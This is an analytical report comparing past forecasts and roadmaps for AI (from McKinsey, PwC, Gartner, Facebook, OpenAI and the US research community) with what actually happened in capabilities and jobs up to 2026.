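| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Expressing emotion appropriately | 2048 | 2031 |
| Coordinating with several others | 2045 | 2035 |
| Logical reasoning and problem-solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Sensing other people's emotions | 2037 | 2030 |
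| Generating new patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 |

McKinsey had expected language understanding to come last of these eight, after emotional reasoning. Matsuo also put language last, but his reason was that words needed grounding in the physical world. McKinsey got the order wrong. *The economic potential of generative AI*, McKinsey's June 2023 report, gives 2027 as the earliest year in the 2017 range for median language understanding and moves that year to 2023. The earliest year in the old range was therefore about four years too late, and the date in the table was about thirty years too late.

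The date for reasoning was also much too late, since o1 passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2025. The date for creativity cannot be scored, because McKinsey named no test for the creativity that business tasks require, and reasonable people still disagree about whether a chatbot that writes a competent advertising slogan is being creative.

McKinsey gave each of the eleven capabilities in the table its own date, as though engineers would solve them separately, but then brought forward eight of those dates at once because of one kind of system.

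McKinsey understood how much automation depended on language. *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* (2015) estimated that existing technology could automate 45% of work activities in the United States, and that machines could automate another 13% if they reached the median human level of language understanding. By 2023 McKinsey had raised its global estimate from about 50% to between 60% and 70%, largely because machines had become better at understanding language. The 2015 conditional forecast agrees well with the 2023 estimate, but this is weak confirmation because McKinsey produced both.

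### One occupation worked through

McKinsey's example of a job that language models would change is the university teacher of English literature, who sets tests and marks students' work. The hours below are invented, but the dates come from the table above. The calculation leaves out capabilities whose dates did not change.

| Activity | Hours a week | Capabilities needed | Date with 2017 estimates | Date if only language moves | Date with 2023 estimates |
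|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email and records | 6 | Language | 2055 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Marking essays | 10 | Language, reasoning | 2055 | 2043 | 2025 |
| Preparing tests and lectures | 8 | Language, creativity | 2055 | 2048 | 2025 |
| Leading discussions and tutoring | 16 | Language, emotional reasoning | 2055 | 2050 | 2033 |

With the 2017 estimates, no part of this job is automatable before 2055, because every activity requires language capabilities not expected until then. Changing only the language date to 2025 makes six of the 40 hours, or 15%, automatable by 2030. The rest of the job moves forward less, because each activity is then limited by the slowest of the other capabilities it needs, such as reasoning for marking. By 2049, the automatable share would be 60% instead of zero.

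With all the 2023 estimates combined, 60% of the job is automatable by 2030. Language was the main obstacle in 2017, but removing it would have mattered much less if reasoning and creativity had not arrived at about the same time.

Between 2017 and 2023, McKinsey raised its estimate of the technical potential for automation by 39 percentage points for education and workforce training, 30 for business and legal professionals, and 29 for scientists and engineers. The increase for builders and farm workers was only four points.

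The method assumes that a machine with all the right capabilities can do the activity, but marking, for example, also requires a person to be accountable for the grade. METR's work on AI agents suggests another weakness, since models that can do each step of a long task still often fail to finish it.

### McKinsey's estimates of adoption

McKinsey used a separate model for adoption, which added three delays to the capability dates. Someone has to turn the capability into a product, the product has to cost less than the worker, and employers then need time to adopt it. For the last delay, McKinsey looked at earlier technologies, which had taken between eight and 28 years to spread.

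In McKinsey's 2017 scenarios, machines would take over half of 2016's working hours at some point between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. In 2023 McKinsey revised the range to 2030–2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The date for language understanding had moved by about thirty years, but the midpoint for adoption moved by only eight, because cheap labour and slow employers delay automation however good the technology is. Neither adoption forecast is due yet, and both will be hard to prove wrong because their ranges span three decades or more.

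*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that current technology could automate about 57% of working hours in the United States. This figure is not comparable with the 60% to 70% estimated in 2023, which covered the whole world. The 57% also comes from the later and more cautious of two scenarios, and the early scenario gives 65% for the United States.

The total consists of 44% for "agents", Yee and colleagues' term for any machines that do non-physical work, and 13% for "robots", their term for any that do physical work. Non-physical activities take up 65% of American working hours, so machines could do about two-thirds of those hours but only a little over a third of the physical ones. The estimate includes technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and Yee and colleagues write that it is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may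 take decades.

### PwC's three waves

PwC published its wave model in February 2018, sorting the waves by the kind of work machines would take over rather than by technique, as DARPA had. PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* draws on an OECD survey of the tasks of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. An algorithm estimated each job's chance of automation from those tasks and the worker's characteristics, and PwC called a job "high risk" if the chance was at least 70%.

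The shares below are medians across the countries and include the earlier waves. The figures for men and women come from PwC's press release.

| Wave | Work affected | Full effect by | All jobs | Women | Men | Clerical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Simple calculation, analysis of structured data | Early 2020s | 3% | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Augmentation | Filling in forms, exchanging information, moving things in warehouses | Late 2020s | 19% | 23% | 16% | 49% |
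| Autonomy | Manual work, and solving problems in changing real-world situations | Mid-2030s | 30% | 26% | 34% | 54% |

PwC's *What jobs first at risk from automation?* (2018) forecast that women would be more exposed at first because many do clerical work, and that men would be more exposed by the 2030s because they drive and operate machines. Men with little education would face the highest long-run risk. Transport had the highest long-run share of jobs at risk, at 52%, and education the lowest, at 8%.

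Only the algorithm wave in PwC's forecast is due. PwC was right about the kind of work affected, but this was easy to predict because the wave was, by its own description in 2018, already well under way. Its 3% figure can't be scored because it is a share of jobs that machines could have taken, and no public record counts those. PwC wrote that its timings were subject to many uncertainties.

The augmentation and autonomy waves are not yet due. PwC's forecast for the augmentation wave looks accurate so far. It expected machines to reduce the need for many programming languages and to build learning algorithms themselves, which fairly describes coding assistants and AI's growing role in AI research. Its high estimate for clerical work also agrees with later studies. The autonomy wave depends heavily on driverless vehicles, which by 2026 ran commercially only in selected cities.

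PwC put professionals and managers at the lowest risk in every wave, with about 10% in high-risk jobs even by the 2030s, partly because they spend more time on "literacy skills", or reading and writing. Professionals spent almost twice the average share of their time on these tasks, and education workers spent about twice the average. But reading and writing turned out to be among the first professional tasks that general-purpose AI could do. Slow adoption doesn't explain this mistake, because PwC based its estimates mainly on technical feasibility.

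### How PwC's percentages depend on the method

PwC's 30% calls for some caution even as an estimate of potential. Frey and Osborne had put 47% of American jobs at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, used the same 70% threshold but looked at the tasks in each person's job, and got around 10%. PwC built on their method and used the same survey, but its figure for the United States was 38%.

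A threshold exaggerates such differences. Suppose that "high risk" means at least a 70% chance of automation, and that half the jobs in a country have a 68% chance and the other half have 20%. The share at high risk is zero. If a slightly different algorithm adds three percentage points to every job's chance, the share becomes 50%, although the average risk rises only from 44% to 47%.

In a July study of the UK, PwC (2018) also estimated how many of the jobs at potential risk would actually be lost. Its central estimate, reported in a September article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), was that about 7 million UK jobs, or 20%, would be displaced and a similar number created. The share at potential risk was 30%, so PwC expected about a third of the potential losses not to happen. It expected the new jobs to come mainly in services such as health care, where an ageing and richer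 population would increase demand. The forecast covers about 20 years, so its end date has not yet passed.

### The $15.7 trillion estimate

PwC's most quoted estimate, from *Sizing the Prize* (2017), is that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, making it up to 14% larger. This implies a world economy of about $112 trillion without AI (15.7 / 0.14). Spread over the 13 years from 2017, the extra 14% is about one percentage point of growth a year.

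PwC's claim cannot be scored, even after 2030, because it is about the difference AI makes to the size of the world economy, and nobody will be able to measure the size the economy would have had without AI. Other events can easily hide an effect of one percentage point a year. The pandemic alone shrank the world economy by about 3% in 2020. PwC also wrote "up to", so any smaller gain would be consistent with the claim.

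Economists can at least argue about the inputs. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), where he estimated AI's effect on American productivity over ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

- about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, are ones that AI can help with
- employers would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks
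- AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%

Acemoglu's result is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% in total over the decade, and he put the gain in GDP at around 1%. PwC's figure for the world was about 14 times as high. Much of the gap arises because PwC modelled an economy that adopts AI widely and buys many new and better products as a result, while Acemoglu assumed that most of the potential would go unused. His estimate is also dated, since one of its inputs comes from judgments people made in 2023 about language models, before reasoning models and capable agents.

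### Gartner's hype cycles

Gartner's hype cycle is a curve of public expectations for a new technology, which climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise slowly to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream adoption accelerates. Each year Gartner's analysts place a few dozen technologies on the curve and estimate how long each will take to reach the plateau: less than two years, two to five, five to ten or more than ten. They can also mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before reaching it.

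These labels forecast adoption, so they are easier to score than estimates of technical potential. The table covers five entries from the yearly chart of emerging technologies.

| Entry | Year of chart | Time to plateau | Expected dates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 2015 | 5–10 years | 2020–2025 | Wrong |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2017 | More than 10 years | After 2027 | Not yet due |
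| General-purpose machine intelligence | 2016 | More than 10 years | After 2026 | Right |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2017 | More than 10 years | After 2027 | Not yet due |
| Conversational user interfaces | 2016 | 5–10 years | 2021–2026 | Right |

Gartner deserves credit for correcting its forecast for autonomous vehicles within two years. Its forecast that general AI was more than ten years from mainstream use had proved right when the ten years ended in August 2026. But the label "more than ten years" is not very informative, because it could mean 11 years or a century, and a system could exist for some time before it reached mainstream use.

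Gartner's entry for conversation gave the most accurate date for language in any of the roadmaps. People in every kind of job were using chatbots by 2026, well within Gartner's window, while McKinsey's experts had expected language understanding to reach the median human level in 2027 at the earliest. But Gartner was thinking of voice assistants and customer-service bots. Its charts from these years have separate entries for conversational interfaces, virtual assistants and machine learning, and none for a large language model that could do the work of all of them. Generative AI first appeared on the emerging-technologies chart in 2020.

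The hype cycle is also hard to score. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the charts and found more than 200 technologies. Dozens appeared for a single year, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as it predicts. When an entry disappears or changes its name, as general AI did between 2016 and 2017, a reader cannot tell whether the analysts have changed their minds.

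### Whose jobs would be exposed

In 2016 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers applied Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to American jobs, grouped by hourly pay. It rated 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour as more likely than not to be automated, compared with 31% of those paying $20 to $40 and 4% of those paying more. The council's economists repeated the finding that December in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* and warned that automation would widen the gap between people with and without degrees.

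PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) estimated that the risk of automation was as high as 46% for British workers with GCSEs (the exams pupils take at 16) or less, against about 12% for the most educated.

These findings agree partly because they share a source. The council used Frey and Osborne's numbers directly, and PwC built on a study that had started from them. Frey and Osborne had assumed that three things would limit computers: handling objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Well-paid jobs involve more creative and social work, so these assumptions did much to determine the result.

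A different method gave nearly the opposite answer before large language models became widely known. Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford, measured how closely the text of AI patents matched the descriptions of tasks in each job, instead of guessing what machines would find hard. *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Brookings Institution, 2019) used his data and found that better-paid and better-educated workers were the most exposed, with graduates several times as exposed as people who had only finished high school. Webb was right about who would be exposed, but his patents were mostly for prediction and optimisation, and he did not foresee that the exposure would come from AI that could write.

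Studies of language models have mostly confirmed this. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed.

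In the 2025 McKinsey analysis, pay hardly separates safe jobs from exposed ones. Yee and colleagues sorted American occupations by how much of the work people, agents and robots could do:

- Jobs that would stay mostly with people, such as nursing and firefighting, pay $71,000 a year on average and employ about a third of the workforce.
- Jobs that agents could mostly do, such as accounting, software development and law, pay $70,000 and employ about 30%.
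- Jobs that robots could mostly do, such as cooking and welding, pay $42,000 and employ about 8%.

The economists of 2016 were right about the last group but missed the much larger one above it. Frey and Osborne looked one or two decades ahead, so their forecast is not yet due, but the evidence so far leans against it. Low-paid work is not safe, however. Call-centre agents and clerks spend most of the day on language, and they rank near the top of almost every list of exposed jobs.

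### What has happened to jobs

A job's exposure to automation does not show whether the worker will lose it or do it faster. Radiology is the best-known example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Yee and colleagues report that the number of American radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models on images. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and the software made the doctors faster at that part.

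The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), studied payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Technology companies were also cutting back because interest rates had risen, but the decline remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm.

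PwC expected little difference between age groups, though it thought some older workers might find it harder to adapt. The payroll records suggest that younger workers have been affected more. One plausible reason is that language models have learned what is in textbooks, which is most of what new graduates know, but less of what people learn on the job.

Other researchers have found no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours. The Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. These results are compatible with a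 fall in hiring among 22-year-olds in a few occupations, which would barely show in an average over all workers. The Danish data also stop in 2024, before agents could do much.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, compares the tasks language models could speed up with the tasks people use them for. In computing and mathematical occupations, the models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people were using Claude for only about 33%. The second figure covers only Anthropic's own models, so the true gap is smaller. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, and tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people.

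## Roadmaps by AI researchers: Facebook, OpenAI and the US research community

Governments and consultants got much of their understanding of AI from researchers and may have misunderstood them, so the plans of people who were building AI are a fairer test of what the field knew. Researchers at Facebook wrote a roadmap in 2015, OpenAI published its goals in 2016, and a large group of mostly academic researchers drew up a 20-year plan for the United States in 2019. All three groups wanted systems with many abilities, but none proposed to build one mainly by having a machine learn from text.

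### Facebook's simulated school

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) complained that the field had spent decades on narrow problems. They wanted a general learner, and thought its two most important abilities would be communication and learning. They would judge it by how fast it learned. For example, a machine that can add should learn to subtract as quickly as a person who starts with the same knowledge.

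"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" proposed training a machine, called the Learner, in a simulated world much like an old text adventure game before it interacted with people. A program called the Teacher sets tasks, answers questions and gives rewards of +1 or −1. Another, the Environment, controls a grid of cells containing walls, water and objects such as apples and pears, and responds to a few fixed commands. The Learner receives everything as a stream of bits. It can tell which bits are rewards but has to learn what the rest mean.

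Researchers write the Teacher's behaviour in advance, so the Teacher can respond only to requests on a fixed list, and it rewards only answers that match one it has stored. Lessons build on each other:

1. **Copying.** The Learner repeats characters and then words. It produces gibberish until it happens to send the command "I move" to the Environment, which earns a reward.
2. **Meaning.** Sending the right words is no longer enough. If a wall stops the Learner from moving, it earns nothing.
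3. **Generalising.** The Teacher tells the Learner to pick an object. At first the Learner tries every object it knows. Once it has learned to look, it looks, sees a pear and picks the pear.
4. **Combining.** The Teacher has the Learner move and look until it sees an apple, then tells it that this is called finding an apple. Later tasks join several such skills together.
5. **Asking.** The Learner earns rewards for asking how to find an apple and following the directions, which is quicker than wandering about.
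6. **Reading.** The Learner learns to read ordinary text, so that it can look things up on the internet, and people take over from the Teacher.

The Learner tries to maximise its average reward over time, so a quick solution is worth more than a slow one. Mikolov and colleagues also wanted a public competition. Developers would have the simulated world for a limited time, and their Learners would then face unfamiliar tasks, perhaps with a Teacher that used a new language. The Learner that mastered the most new tasks in a fixed time would win. They chose this measure because a system that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on it.

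### What Facebook's researchers foresaw

Mikolov and colleagues were right that people would use a general machine through language. They predicted that programming "will likely be done in the future simply through communication in natural language". GitHub's Copilot began to make this true in 2021, and programming agents have taken it much further. The researchers also expected the machine to explain homework, find bugs and read research articles in order to advise a scientist, and people now ask chatbots to do all of these things.

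The Facebook team also judged the order of abilities well. Unlike Matsuo, they thought a machine could start with language alone and learn to handle images later if it needed to. GPT-3 handled only text, and its successors learned to handle images.

They were wrong about how the machine would learn language. They mention learning from large amounts of plain text only as an aside, as something the Learner could also do once the Teacher had taught it to read. This is surprising, because Mikolov was a leading expert on learning from text. For *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), he and three colleagues at Google had trained a program to represent words as lists of numbers, and they later published a set of these lists trained on more than 100 billion words.

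OpenAI used most of the elements of Facebook's roadmap to make ChatGPT, but in the opposite order. It trained the model on text first, then on people's examples and rewards. The model didn't need a simulated world, because it had already learned from text what apples are and how people ask for them.

Mikolov and colleagues also guessed wrong about the machine's design. They favoured a network that grows new parts as it acquires skills, and doubted that a very large network of fixed size would develop a useful internal structure by itself. They worried that such a network would memorise patterns without learning the rule behind them. BERT's success on SWAG showed that this fear was reasonable. But GPT-3 is a very large network of fixed size, and its arithmetic later showed that such a network could do more than memorise.

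The roadmap's only timing is a remark that machines would need "years, if not decades" to compete with people, which is too vague to score. The team admitted that they had no concrete proposal for building the Learner, and *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a paper on planning research towards human-level AI, criticises the roadmap for lacking concrete suggestions on some critical elements. Facebook released software for the simulated world in 2016, but today's assistants were not developed from it.

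### OpenAI's four goals

OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals on 20 June 2016, six months after its launch. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk signed them. The goals had no deadlines, so the fair test is whether OpenAI met them.

| Goal | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure progress with one score across games, robotics and language tasks | Released Universe, a collection of about a thousand games and web tasks, in December 2016 and retired it in 2018 | Dropped |
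| Get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework | Trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019, then closed the robotics team | Not met |
| Build an agent that carries out complex tasks described in language, and asks when the request is unclear | Released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a research agent in February 2025 | Met |
| Train a single agent to solve a wide variety of games | Beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, with a system that played only Dota 2 | Not met |

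The idea behind the first goal was better than its execution. OpenAI wanted to measure how well an agent achieves what its user intends across many settings, which is close to what people now want from a test of agents. But it planned to build the measure from the kinds of environments it used for training, mostly games, and success at games turned out to be a poor predictor of success at office work.

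OpenAI started on the robot quickly. A month later, Keay (2016) reported in *Elon Musk's OpenAI is turning warehouse bots from Fetch Robotics into home helpers* that it was teaching warehouse robots to do chores. But its most famous robot was a single hand that learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, and it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the work, confirmed in 2021 that OpenAI had closed the robotics team and said a shortage of data had held it back. A shortage of data also held back the robots that Japan's planners had hoped for.

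ChatGPT did not complete OpenAI's language goal, which called for an agent that would ask for clarification. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it listed as a fault that the model usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. The research agent of 2025 completed the goal, after eight and a half years, by asking its user questions before it started work.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could play only that game. Google DeepMind's 2022 system Gato came closer to a single agent for everything. The same network played Atari games, described photographs and stacked blocks with a robot arm, though it was mediocre at many of its tasks.

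### From four goals to GPT-3

In 2016 language was one of several projects at OpenAI. OpenAI noted that researchers had good methods for tasks with labelled examples, such as translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation or following complex instructions. It expected to need "new learning algorithms and paradigms".

In April 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described a network trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had been given no sentiment labels, so prediction alone had taught it something about meaning. With a small amount of labelled data added, the network beat the best previous result on a standard sentiment test.

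Google's transformer appeared two months later, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT in June 2018. That model had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. It needed further training on labelled examples of each task, after which it beat the best previous results on nine of twelve tests.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was more than ten times as large as the original GPT and was trained on eight million web pages without labelled examples. Its results were mostly poor. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, but the smallest version had answered no more than 1%. The improvement with size mattered more than the low scores to anyone willing to pay for a larger model.

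In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

OpenAI's work on games proved useful elsewhere. In 2017 the company developed a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation, which improves a system in small steps so that one bad update does not ruin it. OpenAI tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, used it for Dota 2, and then used it to train ChatGPT on people's ratings. The 2016 goals included the correct prediction that progress on any project would probably help the others.

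OpenAI did not foresee the route it would take, but it left room to change course. It reserved a significant share of its effort for fundamental research, including ideas that did not fit its view of the field at the time, and warned that its plans might change. Its goals were easy to abandon because they had no dates or prescribed methods. Officials find it harder to abandon a plan they have published and assigned to ministries. China's flagship research programme, for example, still called for brain-like networks in 2020.

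### The US research community's plan

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) is the most detailed of the three plans. Yolanda Gil was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Bart Selman was about to succeed her. The plan came out of three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019, which involved 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations. It was published on 6 August 2019, almost six months after GPT-2.

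Each workshop produced a research priority:

- **Integrated intelligence** meant combining abilities that researchers had developed separately, such as planning, memory and language, and adapting the result to a particular person or organisation. It also called for open stores of knowledge about the world, with more than a billion facts in a form that machines can use.
- **Meaningful interaction** covered conversation, gesture, emotion and teamwork, as well as systems that explain themselves and don't manipulate people.
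- **Self-aware learning** meant systems that know how far to trust their own answers, learn from a few examples and cope when the world changes. Robots came under this heading.

For each topic, the researchers set a goal for 2040 and milestones along the way, usually at 5, 10 and 15 years. Gil and Selman made success conditional on proper funding, so the milestones are closer to goals than to forecasts, and a missed one may only mean that the funding did not come. A milestone that someone else reached ten years early is more informative, because it shows what the researchers had thought was hard. The table counts years from 2019.

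| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extended conversation on a single topic | 2024 | Met in 2022 by ChatGPT |
| Better ways to learn from few examples or none | 2024 | Met in 2020 by GPT-3 |
| Machine learning that uses scientific knowledge to beat the best physical models in several fields | 2024 | Met, for example in predicting the weather and the shapes of proteins |
| Robots that learn complex activities, such as assembly, from demonstration and simulated practice | 2024 | Partly met: research robots could fold laundry and build cardboard boxes in 2024, mostly after human demonstrations |
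| Users' ordinary interactions provide at least 20% of a system's maintenance and extension | 2024 | Not scorable: nobody publishes such a figure |
| Conversation that changes topic and returns to earlier discussions | 2034 | Met by 2025, when ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations |
| A system that reads a textbook, does the exercises and writes new teaching material | 2034 | Met by about 2024, when chatbots could take in a whole book at once |

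The researchers deserve credit for their milestone on science. They expected gains to come from combining data with established science, as happened with Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023. GraphCast learned from decades of weather records that scientists had reconstructed with the help of a physical model, and it beat the leading European forecasting system on more than 90% of 1,380 measures.

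The researchers got the order of abilities wrong, much as Matsuo did. The plan's section on how machines should represent the world puts robots first, because they thought robotics was the field most likely to find good representations. Conversational agents with broad competence follow after ten years and the textbook reader after fifteen. In fact, the textbook reader existed before any robot could reliably do housework.

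The researchers also misjudged how machines would gain these abilities. Gil and Selman reported that learning from a few examples would probably require richer representations, such as models of cause and effect. Less than ten months later, GPT-3 did it without any such representations designed by its engineers. The researchers also wanted causal models of elementary school science within five years and of high school science within ten. A month after the plan came out, Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on New York's eighth-grade science exam, largely by using language models such as BERT. Aristo's score doesn't show that it had a causal model of science, and the researchers had good reasons to want one, but they had also expected machines to need such models before they could do tasks like these.

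The introduction plainly forecasts that after 20 years of research, AI systems "will be far from having general intelligent capabilities". The forecast is for 2039, but it already looks doubtful.

### How the planners treated GPT-2

The plan's technical chapters do not discuss GPT-2 or large language models. The closest they come is a remark that AI was playing a growing part in producing content, such as predictive text and machine translation. They describe attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as a promising way to forecast traffic. The researchers pointed to the older recurrent networks for combining words into sentences, and suggested joining them to symbolic representations of meaning.

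Timing explains some of this. The last workshop ended on 18 January 2019, and GPT-2 came out on 14 February. Its scores were low, and one weak result didn't justify rewriting a 20-year plan. But Gil and Selman circulated drafts for comment in March and May, so there was time to add a paragraph. BERT, which had strong results, had also appeared a month before the first workshop.

The gap probably reflects what leading academics thought a solution would look like. On 26 October 2018, two weeks after BERT appeared, AAAI (2018) advised the government on updating the national research plan. It named two ways of giving machines common sense, learning from labelled text and writing the knowledge in by hand, and said that both had failed. It asked for labelled data about common-sense situations. BERT used a third way, pretraining on unlabelled text.

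American universities did change their research focus. In August 2021 more than 100 Stanford researchers published a long report on what they called foundation models, meaning large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. The report came two years after the community roadmap and more than a year after GPT-3.

### Who would have the computers

The researchers were right to worry about money. Gil and Selman found that companies had built up data, special-purpose computers and large teams of engineers that universities could not match, and that many professors were leaving for industry. AAAI had made the same complaint and added that companies offered pay and computing facilities that universities could not. The workshop participants saw the shift in resources more clearly than the task force behind the White House research plan, which had expected general-purpose AI to need federal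 money.

Gil and Selman described industry as working mostly on practical, near-term problems while universities studied the fundamental ones, and warned that industrial innovation would be limited without the universities' answers. AAAI thought that existing funding programmes and industry research were unlikely to lead to an understanding of intelligent behaviour. OpenAI, with Microsoft's money, then produced the most general systems yet. Universities had supplied much of the groundwork, including decades of work on neural networks, but the decisive experiments needed more computing power than any university had.

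The roadmap called for a national AI infrastructure to restore the balance. Its main part was a set of research centres, each with ten years of funding and about 100 professors, 200 engineers and 500 students. The government carried out some of this. The National Science Foundation announced its first seven AI institutes in August 2020, at about $20 million each over five years, and in January 2024 it began a pilot scheme to give researchers access to computers, data and models. At about $4 million a year, each institute could support only a small fraction of the staff the researchers had asked for.

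### The three plans compared

| Question | Facebook, 2015 | OpenAI, 2016 | Research community, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | No usable date | No date | Too late by nine or ten years for advanced conversation and textbooks |
| Order of abilities | Right that language could come before sight and movement; wrong that reading would come late | None given | Wrong: robots before conversation |
| Technical route | Wrong: a scripted teacher in a simulated world | Right that language needed a new approach, but did not say which | Wrong: stores of facts and causal models |
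| Breadth | Right: one general learner | Right: general learning methods, not separate products | Partly right: broad assistants, but assembled from parts |
| Builders | None given | Right about itself for language, wrong for robots | Wrong: universities would have to answer the fundamental questions first |

The researchers predicted the breadth of AI systems better than the governments and consultants did. The White House and China's industry ministry thought in terms of separate narrow systems, whereas Facebook's team and OpenAI started from the idea that one system should do many things. Expertise helped much less in predicting how AI would advance and when. The people who knew the methods of their day best also saw those methods' faults most clearly and, like Launchbury at DARPA, concluded that the next step had to be something different. Richard Sutton argued against that habit in his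 essay "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, while the community roadmap was out for comment.

Breadth may also be easier to get right in a research plan than in a government strategy, because a ministry has to say what it will buy, while researchers can aim for a general learner without penalty if they are wrong. OpenAI has the best record of the three partly because it promised so little about how it would reach its goals.

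### Should universities plan for what industry neglects?

A defender of the community roadmap can reply that it was never meant to predict what companies would build. Universities could not have paid for GPT-3, and they do more good by working on problems that companies ignore, so a plan without large language models may have been sensible. Much of the self-aware learning agenda supports this reply. Systems still misjudge their own reliability, fail when conditions change and give untrustworthy explanations, and DARPA's 2026 list of unsolved problems includes versions of all three.

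Gil and Selman treated conversation and language understanding as open problems for universities, to be solved by means other than language models. Their reason for leaving out language models was therefore not that industry had them covered. They also wrote that advertising and product recommendations drove most industrial AI research. By that account, most companies also neglected training very large models on text.

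Researchers can't choose neglected problems without some idea of what companies are about to do. A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2019 on extracting everyday facts for a knowledge store would have finished in 2024, when chatbots could already answer most of the questions the store was for. Expertise in why large networks give confident wrong answers would have been much more useful by then. The roadmap included both topics but gave no indication that one would stay useful much longer than the other.

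A better forecast would also have changed what the researchers asked for. Gil and Selman's examples of shared resources included data sets, software, knowledge repositories and test environments for robots and personal assistants, but not large trained models. Within two years, many university researchers on language needed access to such a model more than anything else, and the companies that owned the models decided who got it.

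## Which assumptions failed, and which held

The table scores the seven groups of roadmaps on the five questions. Where documents in a group disagreed, it names the one the verdict is based on.

| Roadmaps | Date | Order of abilities | Technical route | Breadth | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's three waves | No claim | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Only a goal, which DARPA missed |
| Machine Common Sense and Explainable AI | Too late for text questions | No claim | Half right: learning from text, but not stored facts | Wrong: common sense as a separate service | No claim |
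| White House and JASON | General AI not yet due | No claim | Wrong, though JASON named five unpromising methods correctly | Wrong | Right, except in the White House research plan |
| China's plans | Only goals: some met, those for 2030 mostly not yet due | No claim | Wrong for language | Wrong | Right to let companies choose their methods |
| Japan's strategy and Matsuo | Too late for language, too early for driverless cars | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right about language |
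| McKinsey, PwC and Gartner | McKinsey too late for language; Gartner right | McKinsey wrong | No claim | Wrong | No claim |
| Facebook, OpenAI and the US research community | Community too late | Facebook mostly right; community wrong | Facebook and community wrong; OpenAI left it open | Right, or nearly | OpenAI right about language; community wrong |

The roadmaps predicted some milestones too early and others too late. Six of the seven groups underestimated how many tasks a single trained model could do, and none overestimated it.

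### Six shared assumptions

Nearly everyone assumed that general ability would need a new kind of system. DARPA expected it to come from explanatory models, the White House said nobody had achieved it by extending narrow systems, and the US research community wanted causal models and stores of facts. Facebook's team favoured a network that grows new parts, and OpenAI expected to need new learning algorithms. JASON came closest to disagreeing when it said that deep learning might one day explain a street scene if the training data covered enough of human life. OpenAI then made GPT-3 by enlarging a text predictor it already had. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a more efficient design for ordinary statistical learning, which no roadmap had asked for, although some might count it as the new kind of system.

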